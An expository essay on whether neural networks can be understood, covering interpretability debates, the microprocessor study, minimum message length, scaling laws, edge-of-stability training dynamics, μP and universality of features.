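Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. Let *x* and *y* be 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off. A single unit calculates a score, *ax* + *by* + *c*, and gives a higher output for a higher score. It would need higher scores when exactly one switch is on (*a* + *c* and *b* + *c*) than when both or neither are (*a* + *b* + *c* and *c*). But each pair of scores adds up to *a* + *b* + 2*c*, so no choice of *a*, *b* and *c* can make both scores in the first pair higher than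 both in the second.

Two units that feed into a third can do it. Here are two possible sets of weights, where max(0, …) means "replace anything negative with zero":

Network A: max(0, *x* + *y*) − 2 × max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

Network B: max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*)

| *x* | *y* | Desired output | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
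| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | not in the training data | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two networks detect when exactly one of two switches is on. Network A counts the switches that are on and subtracts two if both are. Network B calculates the size of the difference between the switches' values. Both have the same architecture and fit the four training cases perfectly, so training could produce either, depending on the random starting weights. Someone who knows the architecture, data, objective and learning rule still doesn't know which network they have. If they also know the starting weights, they can find out, but only by repeating the training. The two networks can give different outputs when a switch is stuck halfway.

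Large networks have far more room for such differences. A large enough network that runs repeatedly and reads its own earlier outputs can in principle carry out any computer program.

Guest and colleagues accept that there is something people don't understand, but they think it is the data the network has stored, often in compressed form. On this view, a network is more like a database than a thinker. The writer Ted Chiang pointed out in 2023 that there are better and worse ways to compress data. Given a file with a million sums in it, the best way to shrink it would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The calculator would also answer sums that were never in the file. So even if a network only stores data, we still need to know how it compresses the data. For example, networks A and B both "store" the same four cases but give different answers for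 the fifth.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

Some of this disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Both sides accept that people know a network's units, its purpose and how to train it. We understand neural networks if that knowledge is enough, but mostly don't if understanding requires being able to say what steps a network takes to reach an answer. Guest and colleagues themselves complain that "understanding" is not a technical term in these debates.

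In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta suggests a more precise test of understanding. She borrows it from physicists, who say they understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. An oracle that predicted everything correctly would not give its users this understanding, since they could only ask it one question after another. Chirimuuta thinks that neural networks are not literally black boxes, because their makers know so much about their insides, but that how a network arrives at a particular output is often opaque even to them.

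Neural networks may seem mysterious partly because people expect them to use the features that people would list. In *Bigger than a Blackbox* (2023), Hill considers a network that recognises dogs. People are puzzled when they can't find a unit for "wet nose" or "fur", but she sees no reason why a machine should use those features. People may not use them either, and may instead recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head. She concludes that deep learning is a "white box" whose results we can't force into our familiar concepts.

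This is a good warning against assuming that a network's features correspond to English words. But if a network recognises dogs by an unfamiliar feature, researchers can still try to find out what that feature is and when it fails. Some features are also familiar. Researchers found that AlphaZero, a chess program trained by playing against itself, had learned to calculate things that human players also consider, such as whether a queen is under threat.

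The factual question is how much there is to discover between a network's task and its arithmetic. Guest and colleagues describe networks as statistical models that can only provide correlations. In the switch example, neither switch alone correlates with the right answer, yet both networks get it right. We could broaden the word "correlation" to cover this, but then we could no longer use it to tell the two networks apart.

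Guest and colleagues' complaint about marketing can be fair even if there is a lot left to discover, and *The Black Box Myth* takes this middle position. It argues that we know why chatbots write what they do, because their output comes from the data, but that we don't know the precise mechanism. It accuses the AI industry of turning this ordinary research problem into a myth about itself.

### Tic-tac-toe and Go

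Research could fill the gap only if the trained network has a description that people can grasp. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to doubt that it does:

1. Programmers can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. They understand those lines and can teach them to students.
2. After training, the network's knowledge lies in millions of weights.
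3. Most of that knowledge comes from the world, and much of the world doesn't follow from any simple rule.
4. The trained network may therefore have no short description. So far, people have needed short descriptions in order to understand things.

The paper illustrates the third step with balloons. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could deduce any of these facts from the others. People know many such facts about each of roughly 30,000 kinds of object.

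Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list of rules for Go. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each, there are 10<sup>1600</sup> possible games, and a rule that eliminated half of them would barely make a difference. People have long written instructional books about Go, but none contains enough to make its reader play like the best programs.

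The argument fits a network that learns from photographs better than it fits Go. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Everything it learned about Go came from the rules of the game and the training code, both of which are short. If we also fix the random numbers used in training and how the computers round their results, these determine every weight, so the trained network does have a short and complete description. But this description isn't much use for learning how the network chooses a move, because someone would have to carry out the whole training and then examine the result. Understanding a network therefore requires a short description that people can also draw conclusions from without running it, as in Chirimuuta's test.

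### What a partial description is good for

Even if nobody can describe a whole network briefly, a short description of part of what it does may still be useful. How useful depends on how the network's knowledge is spread out. Suppose skill at a game consists of separate rules, each preventing some of a beginner's mistakes. If the best rule prevents half of them, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, then three rules prevent 87.5%. Suppose instead that there are a million rules, and the second prevents half as many mistakes as the first, the third a third as many, and the thousandth a thousandth as many. Then the best three prevent only 13%, and it takes about 750 to prevent half.

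Lillicrap and Kording believe Go is like the second case, in which whatever rules we leave out still matter a great deal. They add that simplified systems tend to perform badly in complex domains. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to replace the network with its description, but it matters much less to someone who wants to answer one question about the network. Someone who has bet against a chess program, for example, may only need to know how many moves it looks ahead.

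Simple descriptions can be useful even when they are partly false. Chirimuuta describes a method that scientists used for nearly three decades to read intended movements from the brain, for example to steer a robotic arm. It assumed that each neuron fires most for one preferred direction of movement and less for others, following a simple cosine curve, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now think both assumptions are wrong, but the method still worked, partly because people's brains adjusted to its errors as they used it. Later methods predict movements better but are harder to understand.

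Lillicrap and Kording accept that an incomplete model of how the brain controls eye movements might help to predict them. They also think it may one day be possible to understand a network that recognises images. They do not claim that partial descriptions are worthless, nor would their argument support that claim. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) allows for partial understanding in its definition. It defines reverse engineering a system as summarising it both faithfully and briefly, which people can do to a greater or lesser degree. Storing a simulation of the entire system does not count as reverse engineering it.

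A partial description is least useful when we want to know what a network will never do. Knowing how far a chess program looks ahead would not help us rule out a mistake in its stored list of openings.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Researchers have complete access to the networks they study. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) had already tested how much such access helps us understand a system. Inspired by Lazebnik's example of biologists studying a radio, they applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understood completely.

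Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing with acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour.

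First they damaged one transistor at a time by leaving it permanently switched on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. The chip failed at all three games in 1,560 cases, at two in 200 and at only one in 186. The transistors in those 186 cases do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers. If only one game needs a certain kind of addition while it starts up, damage to that part of the chip will stop only that game. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors".

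Other methods gave similarly misleading results:

- **Tuning.** Neuroscientists often look for neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as the brightness of an image. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot on the screen. None of the five that Jonas and Kording show has any direct role in setting the brightness.
- **Rhythms.** The average activity in each region of the chip had rhythms like those in a brain. They were a by-product of the chip's calculations and said little about how information flowed through it.
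- **Influence between regions.** One method counts region A as influencing region B if A's past activity helps to forecast B's. It correctly found that the part of the chip that decodes instructions affects the part that stores certain results. It also missed a real influence in Pitfall and reported a false one in Donkey Kong.
- **Overall patterns.** Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important parts of the design, but knowing about them doesn't tell anyone how the chip adds.

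Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but fell far short of the understanding an electrical engineering student has. More data would not have helped, because they already had all of it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws the same lesson for AI. A complete wiring diagram shows which parts of a system can influence each other, but not what the system computes.

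Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, agreed in an interview with Communications of the ACM that it is hard to work out what a circuit does by inspecting its components. But he argued that one group's failure to understand a chip doesn't mean that a whole field will fail to understand the brain after decades of work on specialised tools and theories. He compared the situation to astronomy, where people catalogued the motions of the planets long before Newton explained them.

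The experiment also made the task harder than necessary. Jonas and Kording tried only three games, and only during startup. They acknowledged that they would have learned much more from damaging transistors if they could have chosen which instructions the chip carried out. If the chip had only been adding, for example, the transistors that mattered would have been the ones involved in adding. It would also have helped to suspect in advance that the chip contained adders, since they could then have looked for them. People who study neural networks can choose the inputs freely, so they can avoid at least the first of these problems.

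Dirnagl, in *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), wondered whether the mistake might be more fundamental, because the brain may not be a computer at all. That is a possible objection to drawing conclusions about brains from chips, but it doesn't apply to artificial neural networks, which are certainly computations. The study's advice to test methods on systems that people already understand has appealed even to researchers in distant fields. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022), for example, recommends it for the study of tinnitus.

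The experiment weakens one reason for pessimism about neural networks. The chip had a clear description in terms of registers, adders and instructions, but standard methods failed to find it. So researchers who can't find a simple description of a trained network can't conclude that none exists. They can't assume that one does exist either, because people designed the chip out of parts they could understand, while nobody designed the network's weights.

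### Are there compact principles of intelligence?

One view is that the training recipe is the only simple description of a network that anyone will ever find. The recipe fits in one sentence: adjust the weights a little at a time so that the network predicts its data better. The trained network is an enormous collection of facts, habits and special cases, because the world it has to predict is full of them.

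The typesetting program TeX is far shorter than Microsoft Word, partly because TeX makes its users learn strict rules. Word lets people put almost anything anywhere, so it needs code for a vast number of combinations. A language model is in the same position because it has to handle anything people might write. But Word's programmers relied on many standard parts, and someone who knows those parts can change one feature without reading the rest of the code, so a long program can still be partly intelligible.

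The history of AI gives this view some support. For decades, researchers tried to write the rules of thought by hand. Their programs did algebra well, but nobody could write rules that let a robot use a camera image of a kitchen to find a jug of milk in the fridge. Networks that learned from examples eventually did much better at recognising objects. As with the microprocessor, though, people's failure to find a simple description doesn't prove that none exists.

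The If Anyone Builds It page argues that intelligence has principles people could understand. The messiness of one mind doesn't rule this out, just as the unpredictable path of each ember doesn't make fire unintelligible. Fire burns in similar ways in many places, which was a clue that there was something general to discover. The page points to a similar regularity in intelligence. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas humans with much the same genes as those who chipped stone axes have designed nuclear reactors. Evolution could not have prepared people for reactors specifically, so their brains must be using something more general.

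This is good evidence that human brains have some general ability. But that ability could just be a good way of learning, as people who believe only in the recipe would expect. To answer them, we need a principle that explains more than the recipe does.

The page mentions one candidate, called minimum message length. It gives a precise meaning to the advice that we should prefer simple explanations. For each hypothesis, we work out how many binary digits, or bits, it takes to send someone both the hypothesis and the data:

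total length = length of the hypothesis + length of the data when the hypothesis is used to encode them

The best hypothesis is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and encode the data with it. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Listing every toss separately takes 1,000 bits. The hypothesis that the coin lands heads 90% of the time lets us use a shorter code for heads, so the tosses take only about 469 bits, and stating the hypothesis takes perhaps ten more. "A witch did it" fits every possible series of tosses equally well, so it doesn't shorten the code, and its total is over 1,000 bits even though it sounds simple.

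This principle helps to explain why prediction is such a productive training goal. A language model's loss, added up over a text, is the length of the second part of the message, up to the choice of units, so a network that predicts better also compresses its data better. But the principle doesn't describe the steps by which a network predicts. Its most general version, the Solomonoff prior, would take every possible program into account, which no computer can do exactly. So there are compact principles about what a good learner should achieve, but it is much less clear that there are any about how it must do so.

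The page concedes that language models may have no complete short description, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. This largely agrees with the view that, for today's networks, we can understand only the training recipe. The remaining disagreement is whether anyone could build a similarly capable machine that people understood, which nobody has yet done.

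### Learning from scratch in the brain

The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies the distinction between the recipe and the result to the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that over 90% of the human brain, including the cortex and the cerebellum, starts out no more useful than a network with random weights and becomes useful only by learning during a person's life. He thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth.

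In Byrnes's view, genes still set the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast different regions learn, so the brain is not a blank slate. What the brain learns also doesn't all have to come from outside. For example, a young bird might be born able to judge what a good song sounds like, and then learn by trial and error how to sing one.

Byrnes argues that the genome is too small to list the connections of the cerebellum's granule cells, which are tiny neurons, one by one. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. An adult has about 50 billion granule cells, so even one yes-or-no choice for each would take over six gigabytes. This doesn't quite prove that the connections are random, since a short rule could produce a regular pattern. But Byrnes also notes that in fruit flies, a similar group of neurons has different connections even in genetically identical animals.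 If the details of the wiring vary by chance, the rest of the brain has to learn what the signals mean.

Many scientists would disagree with Byrnes. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised abilities. Evidence from babies is hard to interpret, because even a three-month-old has been awake and learning for about four million seconds. Byrnes says he is confident mainly because assuming he is right has let him explain many facts about the brain. That is weak evidence for anyone who hasn't checked those explanations.

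If he is right, scientists could work out how the brain learns long before they could describe what any particular brain has learned. Lillicrap and Kording similarly recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns to work, since learning rules and anatomy are probably much simpler than the connections that result. Byrnes thinks that within 20 years, or even five, scientists might understand the learning rules well enough to build a machine that learns like a brain, though he says it could also take 100.

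The builders of such a machine would know its learning rules, but they would not know where in its memory to find a concept like "cure Alzheimer's disease", so they could not easily write code to make the machine pursue it. Byrnes supports research into what trained systems have learned, but he warns against relying on it. Some of what the machine has learned might be as hard to put into words as a good salesman's instincts. Even if researchers could decipher any one item with enough effort, there might be millions of them. And because the machine would keep learning while it worked, they would have to keep rechecking it.

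## What can be predicted about neural networks without looking inside them?

Someone who knows a network's training recipe can often predict how its training will go and how well it will perform, even though they usually can't say what algorithm it has learned. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such predictions are the beginning of a science, which they call learning mechanics after the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects.

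Learning mechanics would be a mathematical theory of how networks change during training. It would describe aggregates, such as the average loss over many examples, instead of tracking each weight. Simon and colleagues think such a theory is hard to develop because training is complex, since nothing about it is hidden.

They see several signs that the complexity is manageable. One is that researchers can solve some very simple networks exactly. Consider a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, that multiplies its input by *a* × *b*, and suppose the right multiplier is *c*. If the weights start out small and equal and training takes tiny steps, the product *s* = *ab* follows

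d*s*/d*t* = 2*s*(*c* − *s*)

for inputs of 1 and a loss of half the squared error. The product grows slowly at first because *s* is small. Starting from 0.01, it takes 0.75 units of time to get halfway to a target of 4, but 2.3 units to get halfway to a target of 1. Larger networks of this kind likewise learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but nobody can solve their equations in this way.

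### Scaling laws

The most useful predictions about ordinary networks came from measurement. OpenAI's *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020) reported that a language model's loss falls as a power law as its size, its data or the computation used in training increases, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. With size fixed, the network's width and depth made very little difference to the loss within a wide range, so they are approximately conditionally irrelevant to it.

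Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and combined size and data in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

- *L* is the loss after training.
- *N* is the number of parameters, which are mostly the network's weights.
- *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
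- *A* and α set how much loss the network's limited size adds, and how fast that part shrinks as the network grows.
- *B* and β do the same for limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from 240 of these training runs, which they read off a published graph. We can use their values to predict the loss of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

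*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/(70 billion)<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2,085.43/(1.4 trillion)<sup>0.3658</sup>

= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

A network would have this loss if it gave the correct next token a probability of about 14% every time. With unlimited size and data, that probability would rise only to about 16%.

The formula also helps people decide how large a network to train, and on how much data, with a fixed amount of computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a network four times as large as Chinchilla, trained on a quarter of the data, would need about the same amount, but its predicted loss is 1.992, which is worse than Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted that a model a quarter the size of an earlier one, Gopher, trained on four times as much data, would make better use of the same computation. They trained Chinchilla to check, and it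 outperformed Gopher. Many developers adopted Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb.

The constants that Hoffmann's team originally published predict a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla, less than 3% below the corrected prediction. But they imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced most of the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. A formula can therefore predict the loss quite well and still be a poor guide to reducing it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found a harmless mistake. The published model sizes differed by up to 15% from those given by a standard formula, but the best ratio stayed near 20 with either set of sizes.

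### How far the laws stretch

Some recent predictions have been very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small networks for particle physics and used it to predict the losses of five networks trained afterwards. The largest error was 0.66%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a related law to networks with 14 and 30 million parameters, and the law also applied to networks with up to 600 million.

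Predictions much further beyond the data are less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and 146 for another. Careless fitting caused part of the difference, but in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

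The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. It adds the effects of size and data, so it implies that a given amount of extra data lowers the loss of a small network as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger networks gain more. As a result, the formula does badly when a network is very large or very small for its data. They raised part of it to a power *k*, which they estimated along with the other constants:

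*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>

This cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for the largest runs in one collection, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in another. For budgets like those of the biggest models, the optimal ratio of data to model size differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that general-purpose curve-fitting methods fit the original Chinchilla data better than the standard formula does. The formula is best treated as a convenient summary of the measurements.

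A scaling law also summarizes *well-tuned* networks. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many different settings, such as different step sizes, and kept the best result for each model size. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four settings per model size, but got an accurate one with 256. Anyone who wants to use a law fitted to small networks therefore has to find good settings first.

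People also have to measure the constants again for each kind of data. For English text, the corrected exponents are 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found 0.485 and 0.298. It also compared the standard formula with a more complicated one, with average errors of 1.03% and 0.82%. The standard formula implies that the loss can never fall below about 0.22, while the other implies that it can approach zero. Both formulas fit the measurements almost equally well, so the measurements can't settle whether the loss has a floor.

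### Can anyone derive the exponents?

Nobody can yet derive the exponents in advance across realistic settings, and Simon and colleagues list this among the field's main open problems. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains why predicting them would be a good test of a theory. An exponent's exact value matters little in itself, but it depends on the data, the architecture and the learning rule together, so a theory that predicted it would probably be right about how the three interact.

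Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have done this for small language models whose performance is limited by their data. Their argument starts from the fact that words far apart in a text tell us less about each other than neighbouring words do:

1. The correlation between tokens *n* places apart weakens roughly as 1/*n*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *p* is a number that we can measure from the text.
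2. In a sample of *D* tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√*D*. A network can learn to use a token *n* places back only if the correlation stands out from this noise, so the furthest usable distance grows as *D*<sup>1/(2*p*)</sup>.
3. Being able to look further back makes the next token easier to predict. If a network can use *n* earlier tokens, the loss that it could still remove by looking further back is roughly proportional to 1/*n*<sup>*q*</sup>.
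4. Putting the last two steps together, this avoidable loss falls as 1/*D*<sup>*q*/(2*p*)</sup>.

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by AI, *p* is 0.88 and *q* is 0.325, so the exponent should be 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, it should be 0.141. Ten times as much data should remove about 35% of the avoidable loss for the stories and 28% for the articles. Networks trained on different amounts of text matched both predictions to within the uncertainty over most of the range.

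This is an impressive result, but it doesn't quite predict the exponent from the text alone, because the team had to train networks to measure *q*. Several types of network gave the same value, which suggests that *q* is a property of the text. The test also covered only connections across a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say they don't know whether the theory holds for the largest models, which learn from trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at a time.

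### The edge of stability

Another prediction concerns the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Suppose that a weight is a distance *x* from the bottom of a valley in the loss, and the valley has curvature λ. The loss there is λ*x*²/2 and its slope is λ*x*. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the distance as follows:

*x* → *x* − ηλ*x* = (1 − ηλ)*x*

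Each step multiplies *x* by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so λ must be positive and less than 2/η. With a step size η of 0.01, λ must be less than 200.

| Curvature λ | Multiplier | Distance from the bottom, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 200 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 250 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

The one-weight network that learned to turn 2 into 6 used a step size of 0.05, well below its limit of 0.25. Because its loss had a curvature of 8, each step of that size multiplied the error in the weight by 0.6. With a step size above 0.25, each step would have left the weight further from the right value.

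A neural network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network to classify small photographs, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered there. This happened for every step size they tried, so the step size alone was enough to predict where the sharpness would level off.

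Training keeps working after the sharpness passes the limit, contrary to the simple calculation, because real valleys change shape as the weights move. For example, suppose that the loss is *yx*²/2, where *y* is a second weight. The curvature in the *x* direction is then *y*, and gradient descent with step size η lowers *y* by η*x*²/2 at each step. If *x* starts at 1, *y* starts at 250 and η is 0.01, *x* at first swings back and forth more and more widely, which makes *y* fall faster. After 12 steps *y* is below 200, the limit for this step size, and by the sixteenth *x* has shrunk to less than 0.5. In real networks, too, the swings push the weights towards places where the loss is less sharply curved, but something else keeps raising the sharpness, so it stays near the limit.

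Simon and colleagues report that researchers can now closely predict the path of the weights in experiments like Cohen's. Researchers can't yet do this in general for ordinary training, where each step uses only a small random sample of the data, and no one can explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. It is also unclear how much sharpness matters. Many researchers think that networks do better on new data when their loss is less sharply curved, but *Thoughts on learning mechanics* suggests that low curvature may merely accompany some more basic property.

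### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists derive the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by imagining infinitely many molecules, and the law works well for a real canister of gas. Some researchers similarly study neural networks whose layers are infinitely wide.

Suppose a layer has *n* units, each with an output of about 1, and the network takes a weighted sum of these outputs. If the initial weights are random and about 1/√*n* in size, the sum starts at about 1 however wide the layer is, because most of the contributions cancel. Training can move all the weights in helpful directions at once, so it only has to change each weight by 1/*n* to change the sum by 1. Compared with the initial weights, that is a change of 10% when *n* is 100 but only 1% when *n* is 10,000.

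An infinitely wide network can learn its task even though its weights hardly move and its units respond to the same things as before training. Researchers call this the lazy regime. They can calculate how well such a network will perform on average because it is mathematically equivalent to an older, simpler statistical method. But most useful networks develop new features during training. An infinitely wide network can also do this, in what is called the rich regime, if its designers scale down its output further, which forces its units to change.

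The difference also appears in networks of ordinary size. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 200 units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units grew and lined up with the three they were imitating. When they multiplied it by 30, the units barely moved, although the loss still fell. So researchers can use a single number in the training setup to predict whether a network is likely to develop new features, but they generally have to examine the network to learn *which* features it has developed. In this experiment, they knew what to expect only because they had built the smaller network themselves.

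### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The theory of the rich regime can help people choose the learning rate, or step size, for large networks. People usually find a good learning rate by trying several, which takes too much computation for the largest networks. They would like to tune it on a small network and reuse it on a large one, but under the standard set-up the best learning rate falls as networks get wider.

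The reason is that small changes add up. With Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. If *n* units feed into another unit and their weights all move in helpful directions, that unit's total input changes by about *n* times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, the input changes by about 1 when the layer has 1,000 units and by about 10 when it has 10,000. A learning rate that works for the narrower network can therefore make training fail in the wider one.

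The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, corrects for this by writing each learning rate as

learning rate = η₀ × width<sup>*c*</sup>

The theory gives the exponent *c* for each type of layer, and people find η₀ by experiment. In this example *c* is −1, so if the best learning rate is 0.001 at a width of 1,000, the rule gives 0.0001 at a width of 10,000. The aim is for every layer to learn as fast as it can without its values growing out of control. Greg Yang and colleagues tested the idea on transformers of different widths. Under the standard set-up, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, but with μP it stayed almost the same. Simon and colleagues compare this kind of theory to the use of the Reynolds number.

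But the theory only guarantees that the best settings stop changing once networks are wide enough. It doesn't specify how wide, and people use the method on networks far narrower than the limit requires. Researchers have some evidence that a few statistics of the weights stabilize quickly as width increases, which may be why the method works so well.

Lourie and colleagues found another possible reason. They tried random settings on networks of different sizes and counted how many came close to the best result. The share was 7.9% for a network with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for one with 134 million. If larger networks are less sensitive to their settings, a learning rate tuned on a small network can work well on a large one without being exactly right. This would also explain why several other ways of carrying settings over to larger networks seem to work.

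### What an average leaves out

All these laws describe aggregates. A network would have the loss we calculated for Chinchilla if it gave every correct token a probability of 14%, or if it gave half of them 90% and the other half about 2%. An engineer who wants to know how the model will complete a particular sentence can't tell from the loss which of these networks it resembles, let alone what it has learned about the subject.

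Even average performance on a particular task can be hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined earlier data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores followed a simple trend closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that networks with the same loss performed about equally well across a set of benchmarks, however they had been trained. These findings are compatible because performance averaged over many tasks can follow the loss smoothly while the score on one of them jumps or even falls.

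The other laws leave out just as much about what a network learns. A sharpness of 200 is equally consistent with a network that identifies birds and one that translates French. Someone who successfully transfers a learning rate from a small network to a large one can expect the large network to train well, but they still don't know what it will represent.

### A physics and a biology of networks

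Simon and colleagues accept this limit and propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks, mechanistic interpretability would be their biology, and a kind of psychology would cover a model's abilities, personality and goals. They think all three are necessary because a quantitative theory of training will by itself be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

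Learning mechanics, which resembles a physics of neural networks, and interpretability, which resembles a biology of them, could help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's values, or that only a few features are active at a time. Learning mechanics might show when these assumptions hold. It might also explain how the mechanisms inside a network form, as evolution explains how organs came about. In return, interpretability researchers would supply discoveries for the theory to explain.

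Simon and colleagues also compare the three fields to Marr's three levels, with physics at the bottom. The fit is loose, because people already know a network's physical level in Marr's sense. Learning mechanics is mostly about how the network came to be the way it is, so the comparison with evolution fits better.

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to seeking a theory of neural networks. Some critics say that decades of work should have produced one by now. They reply that successful large networks are recent, that many more researchers are working on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. Other critics point out that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues agree, but argue that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, and μP supports this argument.

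Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. One reply is that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI on its own, though rapid progress in AI could easily prove this wrong. A stronger reply is that people who have to oversee AI systems will want a theory they can follow, whoever discovers it.

### How useful is the theory so far?

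*Quick paper review*, a LessWrong post, is positive about the paper but finds its applications weak. It argues that the field has mostly explained things people had already observed, and that engineers who train language models say they haven't found it useful. It makes an exception for methods like μP, but adds that people could have found them by experiment or with a very simple model. The argument above about adding up the changes in one layer is nearly such a model. Scaling laws have clearly been useful, but they came from measurements, and theorists are still trying to explain them. That doesn't count against them as science, since the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm also began as patterns in measurements, as Simon and colleagues point out.

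The critic also objects to the title, because learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network and nobody could use it to audit one. Even if it succeeded, it would be a theory of some important aspects of deep learning, leaving out much of what people want to know. This seems right, and little in the paper contradicts it.

A commenter on the review suggests that theorists may need to study the structure of the data, since sophisticated theories of training explain so little about the best language models. Simon and colleagues think that a theory of data is necessary too. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* also expresses a wish for such a theory but reports finding no satisfying one yet. The critic replies that the data can't be the whole answer, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

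The work on TinyStories and Wikipedia supports both sides of this argument. The two numbers in the formula for the exponent describe the text, but the formula applies only to learners that quickly make good use of all the context they can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues expect networks with few layers not to meet this condition.

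## Does understanding one neural network tell us about others?

Learning mechanics starts from the training recipe and predicts averages. Interpretability researchers usually take one trained network apart instead, and hope that what they find will also be true of others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states this hope as a "speculative claim", which it calls universality, that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

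Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some units in one of its early layers respond to curves at a particular angle, and related units cover the other angles. The team worked out from the weights how the network builds these curve detectors out of simpler detectors for lines and curves. They then set weights by hand to make their own version, which behaved much like the original. They also found curve detectors in three other well-known vision networks, and some of the same features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects.

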